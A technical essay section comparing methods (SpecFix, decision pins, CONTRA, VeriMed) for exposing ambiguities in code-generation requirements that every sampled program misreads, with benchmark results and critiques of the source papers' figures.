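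A second model's usefulness depends on how often it finds the intended reading on tasks where all of the first model's samples are wrong, and its average error is a poor guide to that. In the earlier test with two defensible conventions per task, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the unwanted one on 10 of 36 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 11. Those totals would fit any overlap from zero to ten tasks. If the two models' errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about three.

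A second model also adds its own bugs. In the earlier example of a clear requirement and a 3% chance of a bug in each program, ten samples disagreed about 26% of the time. If five of the ten come from a weaker model with a 20% chance of a bug, they disagree about 72% of the time, and each disagreement would trigger a needless question under ClarifyGPT's rule.

One remedy is to ask a question only if at least three of each model's five programs behave alike and the two majorities differ. With the same bug rates, this cuts needless questions to at most 6%. But it also ignores minority readings, so the user gets no question in about half of the cases in each of the first two rows of the table, up from 2.4% and 39%.

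## What can expose a misreading that every sample shares?

More samples, a higher temperature or a second model can turn up a reading that the first model rarely produces. When they don't, the programs have to be compared with something other than each other, such as an example of the intended output or a list of the choices that the requirement leaves open.

### Checking the samples against examples

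All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs misread the requirement about "repeating" connections, and all 20 failed the example that came with it. The example lists the connections (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1). The expected result is only (2, 3), because the other two join the same pair of nodes, but the programs also returned (1, 2).

Jia, Morris and colleagues, in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, build this check into a tool called SpecFix, which rewrites a requirement so that the model's programs pass its examples. They measure *example consistency*, the average share of examples that the sampled programs pass. If behaviour cluster $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the samples and passes a share $e_i$ of the examples, then

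$$EC = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

The programs for the connections requirement form one cluster, which fails the only example, so $EC = 1 \times 0 = 0$. In the earlier "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels" case, 10% of the programs passed both examples and 90% passed neither, so $EC = 0.1$.

An example exposes a shared misreading only if the misreading and the intended reading give different outputs on that example's input. A typical HumanEval+ task has about three examples. If the two readings differ on one input in twenty, three random examples will all miss the difference 86% of the time. A user who knows that the text is unclear can choose a better example, but one who hasn't noticed will probably pick an ordinary case.

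SpecFix works as follows.

1. The model extracts the examples from the requirement and writes 20 programs, which SpecFix sorts into behaviour clusters.
2. If any cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the others.
3. If no cluster does, the model corrects a program from the largest cluster, using the failed examples as a guide. SpecFix selects the corrected program and rejects the original.
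4. The model compares the selected and rejected programs and makes a small change to the requirement, so that it fits the first and rules out the second.
5. SpecFix draws 20 programs from the new text and keeps the change if they do better. It repeats the process up to three times.

Step 3 deals with shared misreadings. In one MBPP task, the function has to calculate a square pyramid's surface area from its "base edge and height", and the example gives 33 for a base edge of 3 and a height of 4. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 treated the height as vertical, which gives about 34.6. If 4 is the slant height, measured along a face, the area is $3^2 + 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 33$. SpecFix corrected the program, then changed "height" to "slant height" in the text, and the model's new programs were all correct.

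The algorithm as published couldn't have accepted that repair. It keeps a new text only if example consistency rises *and* semantic entropy falls, but when all 20 programs agree, entropy is already zero and can't fall further. The experiments probably used a looser rule. According to counts in the preprint by Jia and colleagues, entropy fell after about 80% of the rewrites, rose after 2%, and stayed the same after nearly a fifth. A rule that requires one measure to improve and neither to get worse would accept repairs that raise consistency and leave entropy unchanged. The released toolkit, msv-lab's *SpecFix*, saves the clusters and the rewritten text for each requirement, so users can check what it accepts in practice.

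The preprint's formal definition of a repair also has both inequalities backwards, so it requires higher entropy and lower example consistency. The published version corrects the inequalities but still states the goal as an entropy of 1 and a consistency of 0, when it should be an entropy of 0 and a consistency of 1.

The table shows pass@1 before and after SpecFix for four models from 2024.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
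|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.8% → 92.0% | 79.4% → 82.1% | 37.5% → 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.4% → 87.7% | 79.2% → 82.3% | 29.4% → 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% → 87.6% | 78.2% → 80.6% | 32.3% → 35.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% → 87.6% | 75.8% → 78.5% | 28.6% → 32.6% |
| Share of requirements rewritten | 20–40% | 17–33% | 66–82% |

SpecFix rewrote 44% of the requirements on average and raised the score in all 12 cases. Jia and colleagues report an overall gain of 4.09 points, but the results in the table average 3.7. The preprint, which left out GPT-4o mini and LiveCodeBench, reported that SpecFix rewrote 24% of requirements and raised scores by 4.3 points. However, 4.3 matches the average relative increase in its results, as a percentage, while the average increase in points was about 3.6.

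The automated version of ClarifyGPT had the same examples but gained only about 0.4 points. It gave them to the model to read, whereas SpecFix ran the programs on them. This suggests that models from 2024 often failed to use examples they were given, and newer models may well do better.

When Jia and colleagues removed each of SpecFix's two measures in turn, pass@1 fell by an average of 2.2 points without the examples and 0.9 without entropy. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but the detailed results are clear.) In the preprint's smaller test, with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, entropy alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, examples alone by 4.2%, and both together by 6.8%. So most of the benefit came from information about what the user wanted, rather than from making the programs agree.

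Making the samples agree can even do harm. When several clusters pass all the examples, SpecFix picks the largest and rewrites the requirement to match that cluster's reading. If the user wanted a smaller cluster's reading, the rewrite creates a shared misreading and removes the disagreement that would have led to a question. With GPT-4o on MBPP+, pass@1 rose after the rewrites, but the share of tasks with at least one correct program fell from 84.9% to 82.7%.

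In the preprint, 32% of the rewrites raised pass@1 and 11% lowered it. The published version reports a harmful share of 3.2% and doesn't explain the difference. It attributes most of the harm to close votes between clusters. Jia and colleagues let a simulated user choose between two programs whenever no cluster was clearly the largest. The user made this choice for 10.8% of the rewrites, which halved the harmful share to 1.6%.

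A rewrite made for one model usually helped the others too, raising their pass@1 by about 10% on the affected tasks. This is some evidence that the original wording itself was unclear. But GPT-4o mini's rewrites for MBPP+ lowered the scores of all three other models.

SpecFix also treats every example as correct. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, 5 of the 542 tasks had an example that conflicted with the reference solution, and SpecFix changed the task description to match the mistaken example. The rate is low, but many people have checked these benchmarks, and examples typed in a hurry might be wrong more often.

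### Building a contrast on purpose

Many requirements have no example that separates the readings. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* describes a method for these cases, in which a model lists the points that the requirement leaves open and then builds a contrast for each.

For the requirement "Write a function that takes the radius of a sphere and computes its volume," one point the model might list is what to do with a negative radius. It then writes two throwaway programs, one that raises an error for a negative radius and one that applies the formula anyway, and proposes −2 as an input. The first program raises an error and the second returns −33.51, so the input passes the check. A radius of 3.5 would fail because both programs return the same volume.

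The user sees the input −2 with the two outcomes and picks one. The open point, the input and the chosen outcome form a *decision pin*. The pin goes into the prompt for the real program and later serves as a test of it.

ClarifyGPT would miss this point if all the sampled programs used the formula without checking the radius. A model that never checks the radius unprompted can still write a check when instructed to, so the second reading no longer has to appear in the samples by chance.

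Running the programs matters because models often identify an ambiguity correctly but then propose an input that doesn't separate the readings. For example, the requirements may not say whether a function that finds the smallest number is allowed to reorder the user's list. A model may suggest calling the function on [3, 1, 2], but it returns 1 whether or not it reorders the list, so the test has to check the list after the call.

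The benchmark is the set of 40 tasks described earlier, each with two defensible conventions and a reference program for each convention. When the models listed open points and suggested inputs without building a contrast, the inputs separated the reference programs on 31 tasks for one model and 36 for the other. With the contrast step, both models reached 37 tasks, although not all of those inputs made usable pins.

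| Result, out of 40 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An input separated the two reference programs | 37 | 37 |
| The input was saved and still separated them when all errors counted as equal | 35 | 36 |
| It did so because of the intended choice | 34 (85%) | 36 (90%) |

One pin failed the last test because a reference program had a bug. The task was to extract a digit, and it was unclear whether to count positions from 0 or from 1. The reference programs gave different outputs on the pin's input only because one of them returned 16 as a single digit. Used as a test, this pin would have rejected ten correct programs. Running two programs shows whether their outputs differ on an input, but someone still has to judge whether the ambiguity or a bug caused the difference.

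Tests that a model writes in the ordinary way are a poor substitute. As noted earlier, an average of 42.7% of generated test suites missed the choice between conventions, with a range of 31.0% to 49.5% across the three models.

Asking a model to review the finished work was even less effective. Reviewers given the requirement, the program and its tests mentioned the choice in only 4 of 30 reviews. When they looked for points the requirement itself left open, they mentioned the choice in all 30, but they typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of all points concerned that choice.

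Building contrasts removes some of the irrelevant points but leaves many. Among the points that passed the check, 37% to 40% concerned the intended choice, so a user would answer about two and a half questions for each one that mattered in this benchmark. Some of the other questions may also have been worth asking. No users took part, so the experiments don't show how much work the choices would involve.

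When the prompt contained a pin, all 210 programs that the two models wrote followed it on the recorded input. On other inputs, pins worked no better than a sentence stating the same rule. Pins have the advantage that they can be rerun later, which helped expose a conflict between two rules. One rule was to preserve a number's type, so a function for octagonal numbers should return 29.75 for the input 3.5. The other was a general rule that invalid input must raise an error. When the prompt contained both, both models treated decimals as invalid and rejected 3.5. Neither model identified the conflict from the wording of the rules in five attempts, but running the recorded input revealed it immediately.

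The figures of 85% and 90% probably overstate how well this would work on ordinary requirements. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the tasks, so every hidden choice is one that a current language model can generate. The experiments also don't include TiCoder, so the benefit over choosing tests from ordinary samples is unknown.

### Writing programs for alternative answers

CONTRA, by Fang and colleagues, also starts from possible questions, and it writes three programs for each of two answers. For the connections requirement, one such question might be whether to keep one copy of a repeated connection or none. Three programs would then keep one copy, and the other three would keep none. The two groups would almost certainly give different results for the connections in the example, even though the same question had an information gain of zero when all 20 samples kept one copy.

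The model looks for questions in rounds. In each round, it proposes some questions after seeing the existing list and others after seeing only the requirement, then merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new, or at a fixed limit. Before any programs run, the model judges whether each question concerns the program's required behaviour and whether the requirement already answers it, and keeps only relevant, unanswered questions. To reject a question as already answered, the model must cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

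That second check could fail when every sample shares a misreading. A model that consistently interprets "repeating" as extra copies may cite the word itself as proof and discard the question. Requiring it to cite text makes this less likely, but the model that misread the requirement is still the one judging the question.

CONTRA asks up to five questions one at a time, using earlier answers to choose the next from those remaining. Fang and colleagues tested it on the 419 incomplete tasks of ClarifyCodeBench and 80 complete ones. Precision ($P$) is the share of questions asked that matched a recorded question not yet covered, and recall ($R$) is the share of recorded questions that the method asked. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is low if either is low.

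| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* | | | |
| Model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| *Qwen3.8-27B* | | | |
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |

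CONTRA's F1 was about twice ClarifyGPT's and was the highest with each of the four models. Fang and colleagues ran the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands with the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B. With that model, CONTRA asked over three times as many of the recorded questions as Claude Code, at similar precision. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked something on 5% of the complete tasks, compared with 32.5% for OpenHands.

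Even so, CONTRA missed most of the recorded questions. On average, the questions that passed all the checks covered 50% of the recorded ones, and choosing at most five reduced this to 38%. The researchers say the search finds most of the recorded questions within about four rounds, so the checks must discard many of them.

The effect on the final programs was small. CONTRA's pass@1 was 64.6% with GPT-5.5, about two points higher than when the model decided for itself whether to ask, and 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one point higher. Each gain amounts to fewer than ten tasks. Fang and colleagues also don't separate tasks on which ordinary samples agreed from tasks on which the samples differed, so the better recall is only indirect evidence that CONTRA exposes shared misreadings.

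Writing six programs for every question takes a lot of computation. A faster version checks a question only just before asking it, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two points for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

The add-on for Claude Code applies the same idea after the agent has changed some code. In a demonstration, the agent was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Brotli is a compression format. The agent's code indicated to web servers that it accepted every format an underlying library could decode, including one called zstd. The add-on reported that the user might have wanted Brotli alone, and produced a test that gave different results for the agent's version and a Brotli-only version. The coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, the report took another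 90 seconds and cost $0.17, and the test cost $0.06.

On 40 small changes to six Python projects, the add-on listed 262 decisions. A separate review of the code, by a model that hadn't seen the agent's summary, found 116 that the summary had left out. Many of the entries concern extra changes or unfinished work, so the list isn't a count of ambiguities. The review can catch choices that the agent didn't mention, but it may share the agent's assumptions about what the request means, because Claude Opus 5 did both the coding and the review.

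### Translating requirements into logic

Sampling logical formulas instead of programs might bring out different disagreements. VeriMed, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate each of the 64 hemodialysis requirements into logic five times. The formulas all use the same 85 variables, which stand for things like the blood flow or whether an alarm is on. To compare translations $A$ and $B$, a solver looks for a state of the machine that satisfies one of these conditions:

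$$C \wedge A \wedge \neg B \qquad\text{or}\qquad C \wedge B \wedge \neg A$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $C$ contains background facts, such as that a flow can't be negative. Any solution to either condition is a distinguishing input, and if neither has a solution, the two translations agree in every possible state. For a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, some translations might include both limits, others neither, and others only the upper one. The solver would then return 33 and 40 as the temperatures at which they differ.

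Running programs on random inputs would probably miss this, because a random temperature with several decimal places is hardly ever exactly 33. VeriMed therefore finds some disagreements because it uses a solver, and a solver would also help find disagreements between programs if it could compare them.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* says that disagreement hidden in code may appear in logic, and treats this possibility as a serious doubt about its own method. It cites VeriMed's 12 flagged requirements and a 44% rate of agreement between pairs of translations. That rate can't describe five translations of each requirement, because 52 of the 64 requirements had no disagreement, so at least 81% of the pairs would have agreed. The results also list 14 different translations of one requirement, which five samples couldn't produce.

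The flagged share of 19% is lower than the 33% of MBPP tasks that ClarifyGPT flagged using programs sampled from GPT-4. But the texts and models were different, and nobody has sampled both programs and formulas from the same requirements, so it is unclear whether formulas reveal more than programs.

When translations disagree, VeriMed has the model rewrite the requirement until its translations agree, then shows the new text to the user. This can hide a choice about what the requirement means. One requirement said that a pump gives the patient an anticoagulant, a drug that stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate" and doesn't mention volume. If the machine was also meant to dose by volume, the new translations all share a misreading that the rewrite introduced, and the user would have to notice that "or set volume" is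 missing to catch it.

VeriMed can also compare requirements with each other, which could expose a misreading shared by every translation. One requirement is that the machine must bypass the blood filter when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid "goes beyond permissible limits". Another is that the "conductivity parameter must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". The model translated the second as a fact that always holds, so the dangerous situation in the first could never arise, and the solver flagged the safety response as redundant.

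The second requirement may well have been about the values an operator is allowed to set. VeriMed's rewrite of a similar sentence about temperature changed "parameter" to "setting". The conductivity sentence wasn't among the 12 flagged requirements, so its five translations agreed, and only comparing it with another requirement suggested a problem.

But a misreading can be consistent with the rest of the document. To test this, the researchers changed the meaning of each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. In one case, the machine was supposed to disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm if the fluid was too cold, and the altered version required the opposite. All 64 altered sets of requirements were still consistent. The solver detected 63 of the changes by comparing the altered requirement with the original, but with a real misreading there is no correct version to compare against.

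The method also works well only for some requirements, such as thresholds and alarms. Its formulas describe one moment at a time, so "stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about the current state.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| SpecFix | An example on which the readings differ | Writes the example, and sometimes chooses between two programs |
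| Decision pins | A model that can name the open point and write a program for each reading | Chooses an outcome for every point that passes the check |
| CONTRA | A model that can propose the question and both answers | Answers up to five questions |
| VeriMed | Requirements that fit simple logic, and ideally other requirements to compare them with | Reviews the rewritten text |

Running the samples on examples already in the requirement takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do this first. If every program fails an example, the system can show the user the failure immediately, without rewriting the text. Decision pins and CONTRA take more compute and more effort from the user, but they can cover choices that the examples don't.

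All of these methods can still miss a misreading that every sample shares. In the earlier first-vowel task, the user wanted the first vowel in alphabetical order. Suppose they add an example in which "apple" gives "a". Programs that return the vowel nearest the start of the string pass it, so example consistency is 1 and SpecFix changes nothing. A model asked for open points might list capital letters, strings without vowels, and whether y counts. Each would make a valid pin or a reasonable question for CONTRA, and the user could answer all of them correctly without exposing the misreading. Translations into logic would probably use the position in the string too.

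The string "tuna" would expose the mistake, but a method that searches for useful inputs has no basis for choosing it over "apple" unless someone has already thought of the other reading.
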